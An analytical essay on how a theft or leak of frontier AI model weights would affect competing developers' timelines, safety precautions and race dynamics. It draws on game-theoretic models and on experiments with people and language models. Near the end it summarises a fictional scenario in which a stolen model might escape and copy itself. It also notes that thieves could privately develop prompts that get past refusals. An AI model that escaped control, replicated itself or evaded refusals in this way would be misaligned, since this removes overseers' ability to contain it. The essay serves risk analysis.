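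Current prices suggest that many recipients could afford to run a leaked model. AISI had models attempt a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, both frontier models when Anthropic released them. The same run cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, and a thief would have to find its own hardware and might use it less efficiently. But even at ten times the price, a hundred attempts with an Opus model would cost $85,000, which an organised criminal group could afford.

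Automating research, which Banerjee considers the most valuable use of a stolen model, would cost much more than the other uses. If a rival ran ten thousand copies and each used 100 million tokens a day, inference would cost about $310 million a year at $85 per 100 million tokens, not counting experiments. A large developer or a government could afford that, but most other recipients could not.

Whether these costs will grow is disputed. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by Ord, points out that AI can do longer and longer tasks but that few people have asked what each one costs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at the longest tasks that each new frontier model could complete half the time. It found that the cost of running the model, as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task, had not risen from one model to the next. When it excluded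 runs that cost more than 1/32 of what a person would charge, the length of those tasks still doubled about every three months.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of Ord's reasoning but objects that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. That helps the recipient of a leaked model only if the cost falls while the copy is still worth having. A drop two years after the theft would be too late, because open-weight models would probably have caught up by then.

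The assumption that training has stopped growing looks doubtful too. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 24 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, although it labels the figure speculative. Ord also considers that developers may use extra inference during training, so that each model learns to answer quickly what the previous one needed long reasoning to work out. Anyone who stole the weights would then get the benefit of that computation without having to do it. In an October version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) says only that growing inference at the point of use would "somewhat lower" the importance of open-weight models. That weaker claim fits the evidence better, and it probably applies to stolen weights too.

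### Two developers and a stolen research model

This hypothetical example combines one developer's head start with its rival's shortage of computing power. Developer X has a model that can do 90% of AI research tasks. X can use it to build a much better model in four months, then use that model to build a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people at nearly everything) in another four. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of the computing power, so each of these steps would take Y 20 months. Y would first need 18 months to build a model as good as X's current one.

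X finishes after 8 months whether or not its model leaks. Without the weights, Y finishes after 58 months. If Y gets them today, it takes two steps of 20 months each and finishes after 40. The leak saves Y 18 months and cuts X's lead from 50 months to 32. If both developers were sure of these numbers, X could spend two years on safety and still finish first.

They would not be sure, and the risk to X comes from that uncertainty. Suppose X thinks there is an 80% chance that each of its own steps will take between two and eight months. It knows less about Y, so its range for each of Y's steps is wider, at 5 to 80 months. It also thinks Y would need between 12 and 24 months to match the current model without the weights. Y has to take two steps, so at the low end of these ranges it would arrive in 10 months with the weights. Without them, it would first need 12 months to match the current model,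 for a total of 22.

| | X, if both steps are slow | Y, if everything goes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Y has the weights** | 16 months | 10 months |
| **Y does not have the weights** | 16 months | 22 months |

X can lose only if the model leaks. Without a leak, even a slow X finishes six months before a fast Y. A leak could let a fast Y finish six months before a slow X, although the central estimates still put X 32 months ahead.

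Adding the ends of the ranges exaggerates the danger to X, because Y is unlikely to be lucky at every step. Some of the luck would also help X. If the next model is easy to build, it will be easy for X as well, and X has five times the computing power. Y could overtake X only if something helped Y alone, such as a better method or a data centre that X did not know about, or if something delayed X, such as its own decision to stop and test its models.

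### Varying the computing power

In the example, the leak saves Y 18 months regardless of how many processors it has, but those 18 months are a larger share of a shorter lead. The next table keeps the central estimates and changes only Y's computing power.

| Y's computing power compared with X's | X's lead without a leak | X's lead after a leak | Share of the lead that X loses |
|---|---|---|---|
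| Twice as much | 14 months | None: Y is 4 months ahead | All |
| Equal | 18 months | None: they finish together | All |
| Half | 26 months | 8 months | 69% |
| One fifth | 50 months | 32 months | 36% |
| One sixteenth | 138 months | 120 months | 13% |

Suppose X wants to spend an extra year on safety and still finish first. Without a leak, it can do so in every row. After a leak, it can do so only if Y has no more than two fifths of X's computing power. A leak therefore changes little unless the rival is well equipped, in which case it can decide who wins. AI Frontiers warns of a case like the top row, in which China steals a model that can automate research and runs it on a larger scale than the United States can, because China has ample energy and is willing to build.

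The bottom row is close to the present ratio between the two countries, since the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports. The best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, though researchers would expect about 13 months from the difference in computing power alone. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the expected gap and is worth as much to Chinese companies as having four times as many chips.

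These figures imply that computing power matters less than it does in the example. If a sixteenfold shortage causes a 13-month delay and four times as many chips would halve that delay, then each fourfold shortage adds about six and a half months. A developer with a fifth of the computing power would be seven or eight months behind, whereas in the example it is 32 months behind even with the stolen weights. If that is closer to the truth, a rival's shortage of chips protects owners less than the table suggests.

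But Chinese companies have been catching up with models that they could see and query. Y would not have that help with X's next model if X kept it secret. National totals are also a poor guide to how many chips a single developer can use on one project. A shortage of computing power probably slows a developer by an amount between the results of the two calculations.

### Three dates that a leak can change

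A leak directly changes when the recipient gains a given ability, but not when the owner reaches the next one. In the example, X finishes after eight months in every case, unless it reacts to the leak by speeding up or slowing down. People who say a leak "accelerates AI" often conflate these two dates. A stolen model can bring Y's superintelligence forward by 18 months without bringing forward the world's first, because X was going to build that one anyway.

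A leaked model could save the most time for a project that has to stay hidden. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a proposal for the United States and China to verify an agreement to slow AI development, warns that leaked weights would "greatly accelerate covert projects", though it does not regard this as necessarily fatal. A secret project would struggle to hide a data centre capable of training a frontier model, but running a copy takes less equipment. A project with few chips would still be slow to develop the next model, as Y is.

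The date on which many people have the ability can change separately from the other two dates. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how abilities normally spread. As chips and methods improve, training a model to a given standard gets cheaper, so more people can do it. They call this the access effect. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders build better models than before, which they call the performance effect. The leaders therefore tend to discover each new ability first, while older abilities spread to more people.

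A public leak gives a model's abilities to anyone with the hardware to run it on the day it happens, while a secret theft does not speed up their wider spread. The time a public leak saves depends on how long open-weight models would have taken to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A public leak would therefore usually make these abilities available some months sooner, and perhaps a year sooner for people with ordinary computers, although a large leaked model would be too big for most of those computers.

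AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when network defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good without safeguards. If a model with new hacking abilities leaked on the day it was finished, defenders would have no preparation time. A leaked model that was no better at hacking than the open-weight ones would make less difference. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can already turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

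After a leak, an owner that still has a better model may be able to use it to help defenders keep up. This is more likely to work for software than for biology, because the better model can find a software flaw first and someone can repair it. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

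## How a smaller lead changes the choice between speed and safety

An owner with a small lead may have to choose between completing its precautions and finishing first. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this choice. None of the models discussed here is about leaks, so any conclusion about a leak is an inference from them. But they include factors a leak would change, such as the gap between competitors and what each knows about the other.

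### Two teams and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability at building AI, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

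The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster 30% of the time. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

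Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the runner-up has to go just below *s* − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, and because it values its own success at 1, winning this way is also worth about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. The runner-up is therefore content to lose if

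*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ / *e*), capped at 1. If the leader took more precautions than that, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own precautions and winning. The leader would then cut its precautions to get back in front, and the two would continue until the leader reached Δ / *e*. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own choice, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

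### A leak in the race model

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.6. The leader's safety level is then 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The runner-up could win only with a safety level of 0.15. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 to the runner-up, so it has nothing to gain by racing harder.

Suppose the leader's model then leaks, and the copy helps the runner-up cut the lead to 0.2. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.75, the runner-up could win with a safety level of 0.55, for a payoff of 0.55 instead of the 0.15 it gets from losing. The leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 before the runner-up stops trying to overtake it. This raises the chance of a disaster from 25% to 75%.

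At an enmity of 0.2, the same leak doesn't change the leader's safety level. It is 1 before the leak, because 0.6 / 0.2 is more than 1, and still 1 afterwards, because 0.2 / 0.2 is exactly 1. The runner-up minds losing so little that it won't risk a disaster to win.

| Enmity | Safety with a lead of 0.6 | With a lead of 0.2 | With a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
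| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A leak therefore reduces the leader's precautions only if it leaves the lead smaller than the enmity. When enmity is low, the lead can shrink further before precautions fall, but they then fall faster. When the lead drops from 0.2 to 0.1, safety falls by 0.5 at an enmity of 0.2 but by only 0.1 at an enmity of 1.

The race model doesn't measure leads in months, but we can convert them if we suppose that complete precautions take a year longer than none. A lead of 0.6 is then about seven months, and the leak cuts the time the leader in the example spends on precautions from nine months to three. The leader can spend longer on precautions than its lead because the runner-up also fears a disaster and won't skip all precautions to win. Developer X in the earlier example, which is still 32 months ahead after its model leaks, would take full precautions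 at any level of enmity in the race model.

In the formula, the lead is the gap between the top two teams, whichever is ahead. If a leak put a rival 0.4 ahead of the owner, the rival would choose a safety level of 0.5 at an enmity of 0.8. That is safer than if the owner were still ahead by 0.2. The most dangerous leak in this model leaves the two teams exactly level, because safety then falls to zero at any enmity above zero, however small. Real companies would probably keep some precautions, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

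### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several ways to refine their model. Teams could have a rough idea of each other's capabilities, feel more enmity towards some rivals than others, or be unsure how safe their own systems are. The race could also unfold over time, whereas in their model the teams go straight to the equilibrium. A real company can respond to a leak by shortening its tests for a few months, then return to full testing once it has pulled ahead again.

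Enmity has to cover everything a team loses by coming second, including money. If the second company to build a powerful AI can still find plenty of customers, enmity is low even if the two companies dislike each other. In the derivation above, only the runner-up's enmity affects the result, because the runner-up decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. So the owner's anger at a theft would not by itself change the leader's safety level. But if the owner's government imposed sanctions in response and the thief became more determined to win, the safety level could fall even if the lead stayed the same.

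The race model also treats precautions purely as a delay. But some safety work makes an AI model more reliable, which customers will pay for, so a company might keep doing that work after a leak.

The race model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This omission matters more for leaks because it excludes the harm a criminal group could do with a leaked copy. The model can help explain how a leak affects competing developers, but it does not measure the leak's total risk.

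### Learning how close a rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, each with a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap between them. This makes the race safer when the gap is larger than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, and more dangerous otherwise. On average, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

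*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines countries competing to adopt a powerful and dangerous military technology. According to the paper, learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk, because countries have less reason to race if they discover they are far apart and more reason if they discover they are close.

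A leak narrows the owner's lead, and if both sides know about the leak, they also know that the lead has shrunk. Both the smaller lead and the knowledge of it make the race more dangerous. The exception is a recipient with few processors, which might still be far behind even with the copied weights. If the owner learned how little computing power the recipient had, it could safely keep its precautions.

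False beliefs can also start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their summary of the paper that public knowledge stops competitors from wrongly believing that they are behind. A false rumour of stolen weights could have the same effect as a real theft, because the owner may cut back on testing to defend a lead that isn't under threat from a leak.

In a secret theft, only the thief knows how close the race is. We can apply the race model to this case using the earlier example, in which the leader has a safety level of 0.75 and enmity is 0.8. A rival secretly uses a copy to cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.2. The unaware leader keeps its safety level at 0.75, and the rival wins with a level just under 0.55. The chance of disaster is about 45%, compared with 25% without the theft and 75% if both sides know about it. The thief can keep more of its precautions than if both sides knew, because the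 leader isn't cutting back too. But a leader that never discovers a theft can't stop the next one, and the race model doesn't account for that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. A race is decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, since the highest score always wins. In a less decisive race, an owner that kept all its precautions after a leak would become only somewhat less likely to win, so it would have less reason to cut them.

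### When each firm waits for the other to stop

Unlike the teams in the race model, companies can watch each other and change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said it would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms might continue even when all of them would prefer to stop.

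In this economic model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, there is some risk of a disaster that ends all profits, and the risk may grow as the technology advances. Once both stop, the risk disappears and each firm keeps earning profits from the technology it has built.

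If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from going further, the race has a limit. The limit is the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would never advance again. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

In this model, an advance is worth more to a firm when its rival is close, because the advance wins back more of the market. With one set of the paper's numbers, a firm whose rival never left the starting point would stop when its technology reached about 1.9 on the paper's scale. Two evenly matched firms would continue to about 3.5, where the risk of disaster per unit of time is almost twice as high. If a leak brought a distant rival level, the owner would therefore have more reason to keep going. The model cannot show this directly, because both firms in it advance at the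 same speed.

Firms may continue past the limit if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the risk of disaster continues in the meantime. If the delay is too long, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may continue until there is a disaster. If it is short enough, both eventually stop, and on average they go past the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. A leak would probably lengthen the delay. It is already hard to tell whether a known competitor has stopped developing its models, and it is harder if the competitor is working in secret with a stolen copy.

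Doubts about the rival's intentions are even more damaging. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm might be facing a rival that will never stop, and if the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A firm whose weights were stolen by a competitor will presumably trust that competitor less, so a theft could reduce trust enough to lead to disaster even if it saved the thief very little time.

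Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help firms that distrust each other. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If it takes more than about 2.3 units of time, on average, to learn that a rival has stopped, the firms can still stop on the same day, because waiting to check would be too dangerous. If it takes less than about 0.56 units, they can stop one after the other, because the firm that goes first soon finds out whether its rival will follow. Between those two values, both firms continue until there is a disaster, because checking is quick enough to make each firm wait for the other but too slow to make stopping first worthwhile.

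Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent because a firm would need to rebuild its teams and equipment to start again. A leak would make this assumption less realistic, because a firm that had stopped could use the leaked model to resume from a more advanced point. Its rival would have to allow for that before agreeing to stop.

Distrust can also make firms ignore evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, describes two AI developers that each have a private system for detecting risks. A developer that receives a warning may not act on it for fear of losing its place in the race. If it shares the warning, its rival may suspect it of exaggerating to gain an advantage. The developer would have more to fear from acting alone if its lead were smaller, and a recent theft would give both sides more reason to suspect each other.

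### More competitors

A public leak could also add competitors to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually make the race more dangerous because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. With an enmity of 1, capabilities between 0 and 1, and every team's capability known to all, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

That calculation assumes that the teams' capabilities are unrelated. Recipients of the same leaked model would have similar capabilities, so ten of them might put little more pressure on the leader than one would. In the race model, as long as the owner stays ahead, its safety level depends only on the most capable recipient.

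In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm has to divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, each spends a larger share on speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

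If there are enough competitors, firms will race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 50 to the firm that builds it safely, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If only one firm were able to build AGI, it would choose not to, because it would expect to lose 20 (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 = −20). But if nine other firms are going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 60. Joining as a tenth equal competitor reduces the expected loss to 56, because it gives the firm a one-in-ten chance of winning.

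In this model of the race, a leak would add competitors only if the recipients had enough computing power to develop the next AI model themselves. Most people who download leaked weights do not. A few large companies or governments might, and the race would become more dangerous if having a copy led them to enter it.

A leak also saves the recipient money it would have spent catching up, which leaves it more resources for other things. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer in a race with few firms, because each firm can spend more on both precautions and speed, but they make it more dangerous in a crowded race. A theft by an existing competitor could therefore increase spending on safety in a race between two or three firms, although the thief would also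 be closer to the leader.

A leak could make early release more likely because it makes the recipient's technology more like the owner's. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are closely related. But the paper also finds that competition can delay a release, because each firm would rather let another try the technology first and learn from the result. After a leak, an owner might learn about its own model's faults by watching what happens to people who use the leaked copy.

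### Does falling behind make people less careful?

The models differ on how a leak would affect the firm that receives the copy. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivalry is only moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leak that helped it catch up could therefore make it less cautious. But if competitors are reckless because they are behind, a leak could make the recipient more careful by narrowing the gap.

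The best direct evidence comes from an online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026). Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one other participant to develop a new technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe.

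From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

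Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that people's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

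The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 of the participants. The clearest was that participants tended to copy their opponent's last choice. For example, a participant who had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both players chose Safe would have had about a 65% chance if the opponent had chosen Unsafe instead.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of being ahead depended on what the two players had just done. The next table uses the paper's estimates to show how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each additional step a player was ahead.

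| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | 19% higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

After two Safe choices, being one step further ahead would have lowered a participant's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 43%. The paper gives a significance test only for this row, and the result only just passes the usual threshold (*p* = 0.048). Without players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and no longer significant. In a simpler analysis that gave position the same effect in every situation, people who were ahead seemed to choose Unsafe slightly more often, but this was not significant either.

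Unsafe choices also moved players forward, so people who liked to play Unsafe tended to end up in front. This makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put players there. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates are associations and do not show that one choice caused another.

The rules gave players who were behind another reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher payments at little risk. In the race model, by contrast, a disaster hurts every team. A real company that is behind could also be sued or lose customers if its product caused harm. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how reckless companies become when they fall behind.

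If we take the 26% figure at face value, a leak would make an owner that lost one step of its lead more likely to choose Unsafe, and a recipient that gained one step less likely to choose it, by the same proportion. In the race model, by contrast, a close contest puts pressure on both teams. The experiment can't show which account is right, because the analysis assumed that each extra step had the same effect and did not test whether people took more risks when the race was close.

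### The same race with language models

Companies may eventually let AI systems make some of these decisions. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). The team included Fernández Domingos and Han, so this was not an independent test of their earlier work. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time.

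The AI models did not respond consistently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when its instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, like the problem in the human data, arose because players who choose Unsafe more often are more likely to take the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless its instructions described the executive's attitude to risk.

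Those instructions had a much larger effect than position. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most adventurous raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company used AI to decide how much testing to do, its instructions could therefore affect the decision more than a leak that changed its lead.

It is also unclear how well the AI players understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the players' positions and risks only 22% of the time. The larger models may have done better. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested.

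No player in either experiment suddenly lost part of a lead, as an owner does when its model leaks. Researchers could test the effect of such a loss by giving the trailing player a few free steps halfway through randomly chosen races. If both players then chose Unsafe more often than players in the other races, that would support the idea that a close race is dangerous in itself. If only the player who had been ahead did so, losing ground would be the better explanation.

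## How the developer whose model leaked responds

A developer that discovers a leak can speed up its next model, release the leaked one more widely, tighten security even if that slows other work, combine these responses, or carry on as planned. There is no public record of the developer of a leading closed model making this choice. NovelAI and Meta asked websites to remove copies, Mistral's chief executive joked about the leak, and all three companies went on to newer models. No report suggests that any of them tested its next model less because of the leak.

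The owner has to decide whether to speed up development when it may not know which version the intruder copied, who has it now or how many processors they can run it on. Fireworks needed a month to establish that its intruders had reached customers' models. In the meantime, an owner could rush to stay ahead of a thief that can't catch up, or keep to a relaxed timetable while a rival overtakes it.

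### Speeding up the next model

Suppose the developer expects to finish training its next model in five months, test it for three, and release it in eight. Its nearest rival would have taken 14 months to match that model, but with the leaked copy will take only seven. To be first, the developer must now cut more than a month from its schedule.

The developer could speed up its timetable by cutting its tests from three months to less than two. It could instead take processors away from paying customers and finish training a month early, which would leave almost three months for tests but reduce its revenue. Taking the processors from safety researchers would save the same month without shortening the tests, but the model might have weaker safeguards when the tests began. Because tests come last, any overrun in training would shorten them if the release date stayed fixed.

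Internal precautions may be the easiest to drop, because customers and outside testers would not notice. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. A developer in a hurry could save two weeks on each new model by dropping such a rule.

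### Releasing the leaked model more widely

If a model leaks before its developer has started selling it, the developer may launch early to earn what it can while the model is still ahead. Customers would get a model the developer had not finished testing, but the developer's filters, monitoring and user checks would still apply to them. A more careful developer could give early access only to people who defend computer networks, so they could look for weaknesses at the same time as whoever has the leaked copy.

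Publishing the weights would be a much bigger step. If the files are already on a public website, official publication gives few people access they couldn't already get. It would make the model legal to use, so companies that had feared a lawsuit would adopt it, and the owner could offer them a corrected version. But if only one government or rival has the copy, publication would undo that recipient's advantage by giving everyone else the model too, without the safeguards that run on the owner's servers.

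The developer has reason to retest the model it already sells, even if it releases nothing new. Someone with the weights can search privately for wording that gets past the model's refusals, then use it on the developer's service, which runs the same weights. The developer's filters might catch some of these requests, but it designed them for attackers whose experiments it could see.

### Tightening security

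Better security can still protect the developer's next model, though it can't bring back the leaked copy. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, to January, partly to improve security, although no leak prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make their weights harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, so the delay will set Anthropic's progress back by somewhat less than six weeks.

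A delay like this gives safety staff more time, but stricter security can also make it harder for people to check a company's work. Anthropic made a small change of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks. It had previously promised to show its full, unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is sensitive enough to restrict further. Outside testers who need close access to a model may also find it harder to get after a theft, when the owner is more suspicious of outsiders.

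A delay protects the owner's lead only if it reduces the chance of another theft enough to make up for the lost time. If another theft would shorten the lead by six months, a six-week delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of theft by more than 25 percentage points. If a theft would shorten the lead by a year, a reduction of more than 12.5 points is enough. This calculation counts only the owner's lead, and an owner that also cared about what criminals might do with a copy would accept a longer delay.

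### Continuing as planned

A developer that knows its model has leaked may still carry on as planned because the leaked model is nearly obsolete or the recipient has too little computing power to threaten the developer's lead. In that case, it tests its next model as thoroughly as before.

But an unchanged plan may protect people less than it did before the leak. If the developer was keeping a model with new hacking abilities private to give software companies time to fix vulnerabilities, a leak to criminals shortens that time, even though the developer has kept every safeguard it promised. The developer would have to help those companies work faster, or warn them that someone else might have the model.

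### The argument that a lead pays for caution

The best-known account of why a developer might respond to a leak by racing is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that the most dangerous period will come when AI systems can do AI research and quickly build far more capable successors. A developer may then need to stop for six months to make sure it can control what it has built, or devote a large share of its processors to that problem. A developer with a two-year lead could use part of it this way, but Aschenbrenner expects that one with a two-month lead would not stop at all.

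In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, he applies this to theft. He did not think stealing GPT-4 would help China much. He worries most that China could steal a model able to automate AI research just as the United States was about to use it. The American lead would vanish, and the United States would have to hurry because it would expect China to skip precautions. He also thinks adequate security will take years to build, so a developer that starts too late would have to choose between continuing with weights it can't protect and waiting while its rivals catch up.

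Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader wanting to use its lead for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with a large enough lead takes full precautions because it has no other use for the lead. A real company could use the time to earn more money or get further ahead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company does use its lead this way. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act in line with its mission. He is describing his own company, and he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence, it induces others to do the same. If Mowshowitz is right, some of the time a developer gains from its lead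 only replaces time lost because that developer sped up the race.

Anthropic's six-week delay is also some evidence that a company can be cautious without a large lead, since it was competing closely with OpenAI at the time. But six weeks is much less than the six months Aschenbrenner has in mind, and Anthropic did not have to worry that a thief was already using its model.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) doubts that leads last long enough to be worth much. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and Abiri cites this to argue against governments that want to drop safety rules to win. A gap in test scores does not convert neatly into months of lead, but rivals evidently narrowed it without any known theft of weights. If they can do that again, better security will preserve less of a lead than Aschenbrenner hopes. A developer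 that expects to lose its lead soon anyway also has a reason to use it for safety work while it can.

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that a few American companies would soon be far ahead because they had stopped publishing their methods. Analysts measured gaps of four to ten months in 2026, which do not support that prediction, at least for models the public can use. A reader commenting on *How Did Leo Do*, a review of his forecasts, says that China has not carried out a state-sponsored attack to steal weights. That claim is harder to check, because a successful theft might still be secret.

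### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a scenario about a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It is conjecture about what could happen after a theft, so it is not evidence that real companies or governments would behave the same way.

In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind and short of chips. Chinese leaders consider stealing an OpenBrain model called Agent-1, but OpenBrain would probably notice and improve its security, so they may have only one chance. They must either take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk being unable to get in. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed at which the company improves its AI methods. OpenBrain keeps the model for its own research, partly because its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and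 copy itself if it escaped. China steals the weights in February.

OpenBrain detects the unusual transfer and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because DeepCent has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, while DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

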